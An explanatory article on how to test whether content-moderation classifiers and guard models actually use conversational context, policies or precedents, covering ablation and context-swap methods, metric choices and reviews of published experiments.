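# Testing whether moderation classifiers use context: accuracy by input length and by access to context

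## What it means for a classifier to use context

Moderation classifiers are programs that label messages, images or other content as harmful or harmless, so that a platform can remove harmful items or send them to a person for review. Forums, news sites and game companies use them to check what people write to each other. Companies that build chatbots use a newer kind called a guard model, which is a language model trained or prompted to label another model's inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe.

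The correct label sometimes depends on something outside the message. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a forum post that reads "Keep the hell out". A moderator who sees only those four words will probably call the post toxic, but it is an innocent reply to the previous post, "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?"

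Here, the target is the message the classifier has to label. The context is everything else supplied to help judge it, such as earlier messages, the user's prompt, a written policy or a record of past decisions.

People may judge a target differently after reading its context, so a test set can carry two sets of labels. Annotators who read the context produce in-context labels, and annotators who read only the target produce out-of-context labels. Xenos and colleagues assembled both for 10,000 posts, using the one preceding post as the context. Context can make a message look worse as well as better. For example, 36.6% of the annotators without context called the post "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" toxic, compared with 80% of those who also read the post before it ("Oh Don you are soooo predictable.").

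A test of context use has to score predictions against the in-context labels. A classifier that used the movie question perfectly would pass "Keep the hell out" as harmless, which would be marked wrong against an out-of-context label. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, also scored against in-context labels for an earlier set of Wikipedia comments. They assumed that these labels are more reliable, but in their preliminary trials, annotators who received several preceding comments tended to ignore the context completely, so an in-context label may come from someone who never read the context.

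When the context is a written policy, the correct label is the one the policy implies, so changing the policy can change the label. The SingGuard Team at Ant Group uses this to build training cases for its text and image guard model in *SingGuard* (2026). The team narrows a rule or adds an exemption so that an unsafe case becomes safe while its content stays the same.

### What classifiers receive and what their makers claim

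Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, became the standard tool for scoring toxicity. It takes only the target, a sentence or short text, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the same text therefore gets the same score in any conversation, whoever wrote it and whoever it was about. Most classifiers of the period also scored the target alone. Perspective API will run until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

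Guard models take in much more than the message they judge. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the prompt for this family of guard models contains a definition of the task, a safety policy, a list of categories, the dialogue so far and instructions on the output format. The model then gives a verdict on the user's latest query or the assistant's response. The prompt template for another guard model, presented in *GSPR* (2025), contains a list of unsafe categories, the user's prompt, the model's reply and the question of whether the reply violates any of the categories. Mistral AI offers one service for raw text and another for conversations.

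Companies also make claims about what their classifiers do with the inputs they receive. Mistral AI describes its model as trained to classify the last turn of a conversation "given the conversational context". On its help page *Context analysis*, Unity offers analysis of game chat that can "understand text message context and intent". In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI presents two guard models that "directly interpret a developer-provided policy at inference time", so a developer can write a new policy without retraining the model. Researchers make the claim more generally. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts older classifiers, which were not designed for long and complex contexts, with guard models that are better equipped for "nuanced context".

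### Receipt, reliance and gain

Saying that a classifier uses context conflates three claims. The weakest is that the classifier receives the context. A stronger claim is that its predictions depend on the context, so a different context would sometimes change the label. The strongest, and presumably the one a buyer cares about, is that the context makes the predictions correct more often.

Whether a classifier receives context is mostly a question about software, and a developer can often answer it by reading the code that assembles the input. Documentation alone may mislead. Google's reference page for Perspective's request format lists a field for context, such as an article or a previous comment, but Hartmann and colleagues describe a score that depends on the text alone, and *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) reports that the classifier does not use the surrounding article or thread.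 Pasting the context in front of the target text may not work either, because Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues note is missing from the published documentation. If a 600-character post is placed before the reply to it, the score will be based only on the earlier post.

A classifier may receive context without being affected by it. *SingGuard* warns that guard models with a fixed set of rules often learn to match surface patterns to labels, so a new policy in the prompt may not change the verdict. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports supporting evidence from experiments on image classifiers, in which existing models often recognised risky content but did not reliably follow a changed policy.

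Both of the stronger claims can take the form of a number. Write f(x, c) for the classifier's prediction on target x with context c, and f(x, ∅) for its prediction on the same target with no context. Let S be a slice, which is a subset of the test cases that share some stated property, and let n be the number of cases in it. Context reliance is how often the prediction changes when the tester takes the context away:

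reliance(S) = (number of cases in S where f(x, c) ≠ f(x, ∅)) / n

The tester may also replace c with some other context c′, and f(x, c′) then stands where f(x, ∅) stood. Correct labels play no part in this formula. They do in context gain, which is performance with the context minus performance without it, on the same cases:

gain(S) = M(S, with context) − M(S, without context)

Here M is whatever performance measure the tester has picked. If M is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, and there are only two labels, every changed prediction goes either from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If u predictions improve and v get worse, reliance is (u + v)/n and gain is (u − v)/n.

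Accuracy therefore cannot rise without some reliance, but a classifier can rely on context without becoming more accurate. Suppose that adding the context changes 80 of 1,000 predictions, 45 from wrong to right and 35 from right to wrong. Reliance is 80/1,000, or 8%, and the gain in accuracy is 10/1,000, or one percentage point. If 40 predictions changed in each direction, reliance would still be 8% but the gain would be zero.

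*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested several models by shuffling the list of rules they were given, which changes the context but not the correct labels. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose language model, gave consistent verdicts 89.1% of the time, so roughly one in nine changed. Its accuracy was 77.25% with the rules in their original order and averaged 77.68% after shuffling. The model's predictions did depend on the context, but they depended partly on the order of the rules, which should not matter.

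### Measures of performance

Accuracy is a poor choice of M when harmful cases are rare, because a classifier that flags nothing will score well. Most tests use other measures, which we can define using the same 1,000 cases.

The base rate is the share of harmful cases in a test set or slice. If 200 of the 1,000 cases in a test set are harmful, its base rate is 20%. Slices of the same test set can have different base rates. If 300 of the targets are replies to another message and 90 of those are harmful, the slice of replies has a base rate of 30%.

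Suppose that the classifier, without the context, flags 250 cases, of which 150 are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, 150 out of 200, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 100 out of 800, or 12.5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 150 out of 250, or 60%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 66.7% here. Precision and F1 change with the base rate, even if the classifier's recall and false-positive rate stay fixed.

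Suppose the classifier then receives the context. In 45 of the 80 changes, it withdraws a false alarm, and these are the 45 improvements. In the other 35, it stops flagging a harmful message that it had caught before.

| Measure | Without context | With context | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 86.0% | +1.0 |
| Recall | 75.0% | 57.5% | −17.5 |
| False-positive rate (lower is better) | 12.5% | 6.9% | −5.6 |
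| Precision | 60.0% | 67.6% | +7.6 |
| F1 | 66.7% | 62.2% | −4.5 |

Adding context improved accuracy and precision but lowered F1 and sharply reduced recall. A forum worried about wrongful removals would give more weight to precision, while a helpline worried about missed threats would give more weight to recall, so a claim that context helps means little without a specified measure.

All five measures need a yes-or-no prediction. Many classifiers return a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of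 a harmful and a harmless case (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. A tester who uses scores to measure reliance also has to decide whether a score must cross the threshold or shift by some minimum amount to count as a change.

### Why one overall score is not enough

Makers of guard models usually publish one number per test set, as OpenAI does in its *Technical Report* (2025) on the gpt-oss-safeguard models. One test gives the model several policies at once and counts a case as correct only if the model matches the reference labels under all of them. The larger safeguard model scores 46.3%, against 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the general model it was made from. On a set of moderation cases that OpenAI released in 2022, the safeguard model's F1 is 82.9%, against 80.4% for gpt-oss-120b.

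Either a better grasp of the supplied policies or further training on the kinds of harm they describe would explain the lead. The multi-policy test is probably the harder of the two to pass without reading the policies, which is a point in OpenAI's favour. But the report contains no run in which the policy is absent or different, so we can't tell how much of the 46.3% depends on the policy.

A very high score also does not show whether a classifier uses context, because context seldom changes the label. In the data of Xenos and colleagues, when labels are reduced to toxic or not toxic, the in-context and out-of-context labels agree on 94.7% of posts. A classifier that reproduced the out-of-context labels perfectly would therefore reach 94.7% accuracy against the in-context labels without seeing any context.

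Classifiers that behave quite differently can also get the same overall score. For example, a test set might have 1,000 cases, in 50 of which the context reverses the correct label. One classifier ignores the context and gets 895 of the other 950 cases right, along with 5 of the 50. A second classifier makes good use of the context and gets 860 of the 950 right, along with 40 of the 50, so both have an accuracy of 90%.

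Testers might be able to tell such classifiers apart by splitting the results in three ways. The first is by access to context, where testers run the same cases with and without the context to measure reliance and gain. The second is by whether the correct label depends on the context. Where it does, as in the 50 cases above, a classifier that uses context well should be more accurate than one that does not. The third is by input length. This split takes the least work, because testers can apply it to results they already have without a second set of labels, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Long inputs tend to hold more context, but they may also differ in topic and in the share of harmful cases, and a classifier with a limit like Perspective's will have cut some of them off before the target begins.

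## Comparing a classifier with and without its context

The most direct way to measure context gain is a context ablation, a test that removes the context but keeps the target. Each test case needs a target, its context and an in-context label. The tester runs the classifier on every case with and without the context, keeping the instructions and flagging threshold fixed, then scores both runs against the same labels to calculate the gain and the reliance. If the classifier gives varying answers to identical inputs, the tester should also run the version with context twice to see how many predictions change by chance.

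A tester can sometimes remove context in more than one way. If a classifier takes a single block of text, the tester can delete the earlier post. But a guard model's template may have a slot for the user's prompt, which the tester could leave empty or delete along with its heading. These choices may lead to different scores, so a report of an ablation should state which one the tester made.

### Removing the context or training without it

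A classifier trained only on messages with their context may do badly on a message alone because its training data included no such input. Its accuracy would then fall when the tester removes the context, even if the context had contributed nothing useful. The tester can instead train a second model on messages without context and compare it with the first, so that each model is tested on the kind of input it was trained on.

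O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, compared the two procedures for language models, which predict the next word of a text. They trained models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on about 103 million words of Wikipedia. They then damaged a stretch of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) earlier in the text, leaving the words nearest the target intact, and calculated how much of the stretch's value was lost:

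share lost = (L_damaged − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

L is the average prediction error of a model trained and tested with the damaged stretch, the full stretch or no stretch. A share of 0 means the damage removed nothing the model could use, and a share of 1 means the damaged stretch helped the model no more than having no stretch.

Deleting every word except the nouns removed only 20% of the context's value for targets within 256 tokens of the damaged stretch. For targets further away, models that saw only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs predicted slightly better than models that saw the full text, probably because they overfitted less. O'Connor and Andreas then made similar deletions only at test time, on a model trained with ordinary text, and these did much more harm. Much of that harm came from the strangeness of the input, but someone who ran only the second experiment might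 conclude that the deleted words carried a lot of useful information. The two procedures gave similar results for some kinds of damage, such as shuffling words within groups of three.

O'Connor and Andreas warn that their results may not hold for tasks other than language modelling, so their percentages should not be applied to moderation. The same two procedures can still be used to test a moderation classifier, but they measure different things. Suppose that a deployed classifier is 88% accurate with the context and 78% accurate without it, while a second model trained on targets alone reaches 87%. The context adds about one point of accuracy for a model of this kind. The deployed classifier loses ten points without it, mostly because it has not learned to work from the target alone. If the deployed classifier instead stays at 88% when the context is removed, it gains no accuracy from the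 context, however much a newly trained model might gain.

The result of comparing two trained models also depends on what information that type of model can extract from the text. O'Connor and Andreas give the example of a text containing a scrambled version of a user's password. In principle it almost determines the password, but no known efficient program can recover the password from it, so training a model with that text would not help it predict the password. Similarly, a conversation that does not help a small classifier may still help a larger one or a human moderator.

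Removing context at test time is a fairer test if the model has been trained on inputs with missing text. O'Connor and Andreas prepared a model for their test-time experiments by randomly replacing part of the earlier text with blank tokens during training. A developer could likewise drop the context from some of a moderation classifier's training cases.

### The 2020 experiment on Wikipedia comments

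Pavlopoulos and colleagues ran an early and much-cited comparison on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. They drew 20,000 comments at random. Crowd workers labelled 10,000 without context and the other 10,000 after also seeing the parent comment (the one being replied to) and the discussion title. Only 59 comments in the first set and 151 in the second were toxic, based on the average of three workers' judgements.

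The team trained two kinds of classifier on this data. The BiLSTM is a fairly simple neural network that reads a text in both directions, and BERT is a larger network already trained on a lot of general text. To add the parent comment, they either gave it to a separate BiLSTM and combined the outputs, or gave BERT the parent and the target as one text with a separator between them. They trained each version once on the out-of-context labels and once on the in-context labels.

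They also tested Perspective and BERT-CCTK, two classifiers trained on larger collections of comments without context. BERT-CCTK is a copy of BERT trained on 100,000 comments from a public toxicity dataset. At test time, the team joined the parent and target comments into one text.

All the tests used comments with in-context labels. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100, averaged over five random train/test splits.

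| Classifier and way of adding the parent | Training labels | Target only | Parent added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, second BiLSTM for the parent | Out-of-context | 56.48 | 56.13 | −0.35 |
| BiLSTM, second BiLSTM for the parent | In-context | 56.38 | 58.00 | +1.62 |
| BERT, BiLSTM for the parent | Out-of-context | 75.94 | 74.60 | −1.34 |
| BERT, BiLSTM for the parent | In-context | 73.49 | 74.46 | +0.97 |
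| BERT, parent and target as one text | Out-of-context | 75.94 | 73.29 | −2.65 |
| BERT, parent and target as one text | In-context | 73.49 | 73.54 | +0.05 |
| BERT-CCTK, joined at test time | Other data | 78.08 | 81.69 | +3.61 |
| Perspective, joined at test time | Other data | 79.27 | 81.89 | +2.62 |

The first six rows compare models trained with and without the parent, and adding the parent gives no consistent gain. Scores fell for all three models trained on out-of-context labels and rose for all three trained on in-context labels. This would make sense, since a model can't learn how the parent changes a reply's meaning from labels by people who never saw the parent. But the scores have standard errors of 1.3 to 3.9 points, so the pattern could easily be chance.

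Perspective and BERT-CCTK gained more, but the team found no statistically significant difference for them either. Even significant gains would be hard to interpret. Joined texts were unfamiliar input for both classifiers, which should have reduced any gain from context. But both classifiers score the toxicity of whatever text they receive, so a hostile parent would tend to raise the score of the pair. If toxic replies often follow hostile comments, AUROC could rise without the classifier using the parent to interpret the reply.

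Pavlopoulos and colleagues attribute the null result to the rarity of comments whose label depends on context, which made up 5.2% of a separate sample of 250. The classifiers had few such comments to learn from, and misclassifying them had little effect on test scores. Each training set held 60% of the data, or about 90 toxic comments with in-context labels or 35 with out-of-context labels. Most of these were presumably toxic with or without the parent comment. The test sets held about 30 toxic comments each, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a gain.

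The annotators also saw the discussion title, which no classifier received, so some in-context labels may depend on it. The experiment is weak evidence about how much a classifier could gain from context if it had enough suitable cases to learn from.

### Why some studies find gains and others do not

Other researchers have reported clear gains from adding context, and *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) summarises several of them. Gao and Huang (2017) added usernames and article titles to comments on news articles, which raised their classifier's F1 by 5 points. Markov and Daelemans (2022) added previous replies to Facebook comments about migrants and gained 6 points in identifying the target of the hate speech. Pérez and colleagues (2023) added article titles and earlier comments, and gained 2 points when the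 classifier only had to decide whether a comment was hateful and 6 when it chose among several categories.

Menini and colleagues (2021) got the opposite result with tweets. They had annotators relabel more than 8,000 tweets after reading up to five previous tweets, and the share labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10%. Their classifiers nevertheless did worse with the earlier tweets than without them.

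Menini and colleagues and Pavlopoulos and colleagues both used in-context labels, so these do not explain the disagreement, but the quality of the labels may matter. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) rechecked the 1,070 tweets in the Menini data whose label changed when annotators saw the context. They judged the in-context label to be mistaken for 10% of these tweets and arbitrary for another 14%. A classifier that used the context perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on some of them.

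The task probably matters more. A comment's own words often show whether it is hateful, but when a reply refers to "them", the earlier comments may be needed to identify whom it attacks. This would fit the 6-point gain in identifying targets and the larger of the two gains that Pérez and colleagues found. Lin (2022) is a counterexample. Adding Wikipedia descriptions of the people and organisations named in tweets raised macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) by 10 points on the yes-or-no question but lowered it by 11 on detailed categories. When Brook and Markov rebuilt this method, it lost 2 points on the first task and 4 on the second, so even a large reported gain may not replicate.

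The studies also differ in the kind of context they provide. Article titles and usernames recur across many comments, while a parent comment usually has only a handful of replies. According to Pavlopoulos and colleagues, the roughly 1,500 comments in Gao and Huang's data came from the discussions of only ten articles. If some of those articles attracted more hate than others, a classifier could improve by learning how much hate each title typically attracts. It could also learn which usernames belong to repeat offenders. Such a gain might be useful to a news site, but it would not show that the classifier can use the conversation to interpret a comment.

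Brook and Markov's own experiment used another kind of context: background information that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote about each post. They tested it on 21,480 tweets from the accounts of known hate groups. About 38% of the tweets were hateful, mostly in veiled ways. They turned the posts and the background information into lists of numbers called embeddings and trained a small neural network on them.

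Without the background, macro F1 was 0.72. It rose to 0.75 when the post and the background were embedded separately and the embeddings concatenated, but only to 0.73 when the background was appended to the post before embedding. The background was more than four times as long as the average post, and Brook and Markov had expected that it might outweigh the post if the two were merged. Two more elaborate ways of combining them lowered the score to 0.71. Depending on the method, the same context raised the score by as much as three points or lowered it by one, so a null result from a single method does not show that the context is useless.

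Gemini wrote this background from the post and its general knowledge, so unlike a parent comment, it contains nothing from the conversation. The prompt also asked for implicit meanings and rhetorical devices, so the classifier may have improved by using Gemini's interpretation of the post. On a second dataset, of misogynous memes, the background raised macro F1 from 0.79 to 0.85, but Gemini scored 0.86 when asked to classify the memes directly. This explanation is less complete for the tweets, where Gemini alone scored 0.70, lower than the network without the background.

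The gain on tweets also came with new mistakes. The network with background missed 158 hateful posts that the network without it had caught, including "Yes kill all Christians", and wrongly flagged 187 harmless posts that the other had passed. Together these make up about 8% of the test set. Not all of them can be attributed to the background, because two networks trained separately will disagree on some cases even with the same inputs. Comparing two networks trained without the background would show how often this happens.

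### Separating rules, precedents and allowed answers

Recent moderation models often receive several kinds of context at once, so an ablation that removes all of it can't show which part mattered. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev and Laya, two models that read instructions in ordinary language but return a choice or a probability instead of a written reply. They varied three parts of the context separately: the text of the rules, precedents (the five most similar earlier messages and the decisions on them), and the list of answers the model could choose from.

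The main test used PluRule, a dataset of paired Reddit comments. In each pair, one comment broke a particular rule of its community and the other complied with it. To answer correctly, the model has to name the broken rule or choose "no rules broken". The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the six largest communities.

| Rule text | Precedents | Allowed answers | Jev | Laya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
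| Yes | No | All rules | 52.7 | 38.1 |
| Yes | Yes | All rules | 65.1 | 36.7 |
| No | Yes | Only rules broken in the precedents | 72.5 | 46.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Only rules broken in the precedents | 71.1 | 48.9 |

When both runs allowed all rules as answers, adding precedents raised Jev's accuracy by 12.4 points (95% confidence interval 11.6 to 13.1) and lowered Laya's by 1.4. Replacing the rule text with precedents raised Jev's accuracy by almost 20 points, from 52.7% to 72.5%, but this also shortened the list of allowed answers, so the precedents may not account for all of the gain. When both runs used the short list, adding the rule text lowered Jev's accuracy by 1.4 points and raised Laya's by 2.

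A short list helps by excluding wrong answers before the model chooses. In a smaller version of the test, which kept the precedents separate from the test cases, 8.9% of cases had only one allowed answer, so the system returned it without running the model. The list can also make a model more lenient. On PluRule's own test set, which covers many more communities, shortening the list raised Jev's score from 53.6% to 58.2% when it had both rules and precedents, but the share of violations for which it named the correct rule fell from 43.9% to 28.7%. Half of the comments in PluRule count as compliant, so a program that always answers "no rules broken" would score 50%.

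Mazzoni and Failla repeated the experiment on HateModerate, a set of sentences labelled under 41 parts of Facebook's hate-speech policy. Precedents improved Jev's score from 29.4% to 51.6% when it could choose any part of the policy. With the list of answers fixed, adding the written policy to the precedents didn't help either model. Jev went from 50.9% to 50.8% and Laya stayed at 22.6%. Both models saw the names of the policy categories in both runs, so the full descriptions may have added little to the names. These results don't support the idea that the two models benefit from reading a policy in detail once they have examples of how it is applied.

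Kachwala and colleagues (2026), who created the PluRule dataset, also used it to test OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting, with and without the surrounding discussion (cited in Mazzoni and Failla). The model answered 55.0% of cases correctly when it saw the comment without its discussion, and at best 57.7% with the full context, which included the discussion, the original submission, information about the user and images. The gain of 2.7 points is small for so much added material, though the model started only five points above the 50% baseline.

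### Why context can increase flagging without improving judgement

Adding context can raise or lower all of a classifier's scores, which can change its F1 even if it gets no better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. In the earlier AUROC example, the two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and the three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags one harmful and one harmless case, so its F1 is 50%. If adding context moves every score halfway to 1, the harmful cases score 0.95 and 0.70, the harmless ones score 0.80, 0.65 and 0.55, and the classifier flags all five. F1 rises to 57%, but AUROC remains 5/6 because the cases are still in the same order.

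Laya's results are a more extreme version of this. Mazzoni and Failla gave both models posts from two offensive-language datasets, OLID and HateXplain, first alone and then with five labelled precedents. Each model returned a probability that the post was offensive, and a probability above 0.5 counted as a flag. Each cell below gives the result without precedents, then the result with them.

| Dataset and model | Posts flagged (%) | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | AUROC |
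|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID, Jev | 47.3 → 40.4 | 69.7 → 74.0 | 62.3 → 64.6 | 0.789 → 0.816 |
| OLID, Laya | 34.3 → 74.3 | 74.5 → 52.9 | 62.0 → 56.1 | 0.800 → 0.702 |
| HateXplain, Jev | 81.1 → 67.0 | 56.3 → 63.3 | 64.5 → 66.3 | 0.749 → 0.755 |
| HateXplain, Laya | 60.8 → 97.4 | 56.1 → 43.3 | 57.3 → 59.3 | 0.604 → 0.515 |

On HateXplain, the precedents raised Laya's F1 by two points, but its AUROC fell almost to the level of random guessing. About 42% of the posts are offensive, so a program that flagged every post would have an F1 of 59.2%, about the same as Laya's.

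Mazzoni and Failla do not establish why Laya flagged so much more. Earlier research they cite found that language models can be biased towards the most common label among their examples, but that seems unlikely to be the cause on OLID, where only a third of the posts are offensive. Laya may instead react to offensive language anywhere in its input, including the precedents. Five precedents drawn at random from OLID would include at least one offensive post about 86% of the time. The actual precedents were chosen for their similarity to the target, so this figure is only a rough guide.

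Context can also improve AUROC while lowering accuracy. On a third dataset, of posts from the social network Bluesky, precedents raised Laya's AUROC from 0.658 to 0.723 but reduced its accuracy from 62.2% to 50.5%, because it flagged far too many posts. A tester who looked only at accuracy would conclude that precedents had made the model worse, when a higher threshold might have turned the loss into a gain. It is therefore worth reporting AUROC and the share of cases flagged alongside any gain in accuracy or F1, and choosing the threshold separately for each condition, using cases outside the test set.

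A shift in flagging can also distort research that uses a guard model as a judge. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) set up conversations in which a simulated user kept pursuing a harmful request. Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, labelled each reply from the three language models under test. The share of replies labelled safe fell from 85–100% at the start to 15–44% at the deepest point, 101 messages after the opening request. The replies may well have become more harmful, but if the judge's input included the whole conversation, the accumulating hostile messages could also have affected its labels.

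Salmani and Lewis acknowledge this risk and mention an initial comparison between scoring with the full conversation and scoring single turns, but publish no figures from it. Another of their results is some evidence against the worry. Llama Guard generally labelled a growing share of the simulated user's messages as safe as the conversations went on. If the accumulated text had pushed every verdict towards "unsafe", that share should have fallen too, provided Llama Guard was given the same history when it labelled both sides of the conversation.

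## What a context-blind model proves, and what changing the context adds

Some of the experiments above found little or no gain from context, and it is tempting to conclude that the classifiers in them ignore their context. The argument usually relies on a context-blind model, which is a model trained or run on the target alone:

1. A context-blind model scores as well as the full model on this test.
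2. A model that used the context would score better than a context-blind model.
3. Therefore, the full model ignores the context.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. To show that the scores are equal, a tester needs a large test and a fair comparison. The 2020 experiment on Wikipedia comments was probably too small to distinguish equal scores from moderately different ones. The two models should also be of the same type and trained on the same data, because a strong model that can't see the context can match a weak model that can, even if the weak one uses it.

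The weaker premise is usually that using context would raise the score. Context can improve accuracy only on cases that a model would get wrong from the target alone. Such cases are rare in the data of Xenos and colleagues, where even perfect use of the parent comment would add only 5.3 points to the accuracy of a blind model that reproduced the out-of-context labels. A model that uses context may also make new errors on easy cases, which cancel the gains. That is why the two classifiers in the opening section tied at 90% accuracy, although only one of them used the context. A blind model with 90% accuracy would match both, and the argument would lead to the false conclusion that both ignore the context.

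A high score from a blind model is therefore mainly evidence about the test. It shows how well a model can score without the context, but not how any particular model reached its score.

### The same argument in natural language inference

Researchers have examined this argument most closely in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives a context sentence, such as "A man is sitting in a dim restaurant", and a target sentence, such as "He is eating food". It labels the pair "entailment" if the context implies the target, "contradiction" if the context rules it out, and "neutral" if it does neither. Because the label describes a relation between the two sentences, a model given only the target should do no better than always guessing the most common label.

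In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a context-blind model on each of ten datasets. It was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six datasets and equally accurate on the other four. The table gives its accuracy on five of the ten test sets, alongside the best published result at the time.

| Dataset | Most common label (%) | Target only (%) | Best published result (%) |
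|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| SPR | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| SciTail | 60.0 | 66.6 | 77.3 |
| FN+ | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.5 |
| SICK | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |

The blind model did so well on SNLI partly because of how the dataset was built. Its makers showed crowd workers a context sentence and asked them to write a target for each label, and the workers favoured certain words for certain labels. The best full model was still 20 points ahead on SNLI. On SPR the blind model beat the best published result, but that result was the dataset's original baseline, so the full model it beat may have been weak.

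These results show that a full model could get many of its correct answers without the context. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether full models actually ignore it. They trained two copies of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on SNLI. The copy trained without the context reached 70% accuracy, and the copy trained with it reached 91%. On a related task, judging whether a new sentence makes a claim more or less likely, the scores were 65% and 82%.

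They then selected test cases that either the blind model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. For example, one target says that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original context, she walked an ox through a green field, which contradicts the target. In the edited context, she rode the ox in the Sahara, which implies it. One of the two researchers edited all 600 cases, and the other labelled them without seeing the old or the intended label. Their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 and 0.76 on the two tasks (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

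A blind model gives the same answer before and after the edit, so it must fail every edited case that it originally got right. The full model was right on 73% of the edited SNLI cases, averaged over the six possible changes of label, and on about 75% of the others. The word-counting model, which also had access to the context, was right on only 16% and 24%, so the edits had not simply added telltale words. In many of these cases, the blind model was already right on the original version, so the full model could not beat it there, but the full model's answers still followed the context when it changed.

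The full model used context better for some label changes than for others. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy on edited cases as consistently above 70%, but it was 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Moderation tests could usefully report accuracy separately for edits that make a harmless message harmful and edits that do the reverse.

Even if a blind model does badly and a full model does well, the full model may not understand the context. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by altering SNLI. In one version, they copied every target three times, gave each copy a different label and replaced its context with the name of that label. A blind model can only guess, while a full model can score 100% by copying the label from the context. In another version, they put one code word in the context and one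 in the target. Each word alone is compatible with all three labels, but the pair identifies the label, so even a model that saw only the context could only guess.

They found a milder version of the problem in the real SNLI data. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% with the target alone, 74.6% with the target and only the last noun of the context, and 88.3% with the full context. With the added noun "camera", it now correctly classified the target "The young boy is crying". The most similar training examples described people smiling at cameras, which contradicts crying. Some of the gain from context may therefore come from such associations, which would fail on a boy crying in front of a camera.

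In moderation, as in language inference, a strong blind model does not show that the full model ignores context, and a gain over the blind model does not show that the full model interprets the context properly. But while a strong blind score in language inference reveals a flaw in the dataset, a moderation classifier that flags an explicit threat without reading the thread is probably working correctly. Srikanth and Rudinger's percentages do not apply to moderation, since they describe one model on a task where the context always matters.

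### Swapping the context

Srikanth and Rudinger's edits are an example of a context swap, a test that replaces the context and keeps the target the same. A tester can give a moderation classifier the same reply with no context, with a randomly chosen thread, with another thread on the same topic, and with a thread edited to reverse the correct label. The tester should also include a hostile thread that leaves the reply harmless, because it is easy to mistake a classifier that reacts to hostile words anywhere in its input for one that understands the thread.

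The table shows what four kinds of classifier should do with the reply "Do it tonight" after different earlier messages. The entries are predictions from the definitions, not measurements, and they assume that added text makes the over-reactive classifier flag more.

| Earlier message | Correct verdict | Ignores context | Reacts to any added text | Reacts to hostility in the thread | Uses context correctly |
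|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Original: "I keep meaning to repaint the kitchen." | Pass | Pass | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Random: "The new bus timetable starts on Monday." | Pass | Pass | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Same topic: "I still have to sand the cupboards." | Pass | Pass | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Hostile: "My idiot brother says I'll never paint that kitchen." | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag | Pass |
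| Label-reversing: "I want to go to my ex's house, but the court ordered me to stay away." | Flag | Pass | Flag | Pass | Flag |

No single message separates all four classifiers, but the hostile and label-reversing messages together do. With only the label-reversing message, a tester would give a perfect score to the classifier that reacts to any added text. The random message alone would not distinguish the other three. The wording of the edits also matters, because if the label-reversing message had been about burning down the ex's house, the classifier that reacts to hostility would also have flagged the reply, but for the wrong reason.

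Real classifiers will probably mix these behaviours, so a tester would need many targets and would report, for each kind of context, how often the verdict changes and how often it is correct. The hostile thread also tests whether a guard model follows its instructions. For example, *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), a study of guard models with retrieved documents in their input, uses a prompt to request a verdict on the last user message only.

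Testing a classifier with random threads helps explain why adding context improves its accuracy. Suppose its accuracy, scored against the original in-context labels, is 80% with no context, 82% with random threads, 83% with threads on the same topic and 85% with the real ones. Two of the five points appear even when the thread is unrelated to the reply, perhaps because the classifier works better on inputs of the length it was trained on. Matching the topic adds one more point, and the remaining two come from something specific to the real thread.

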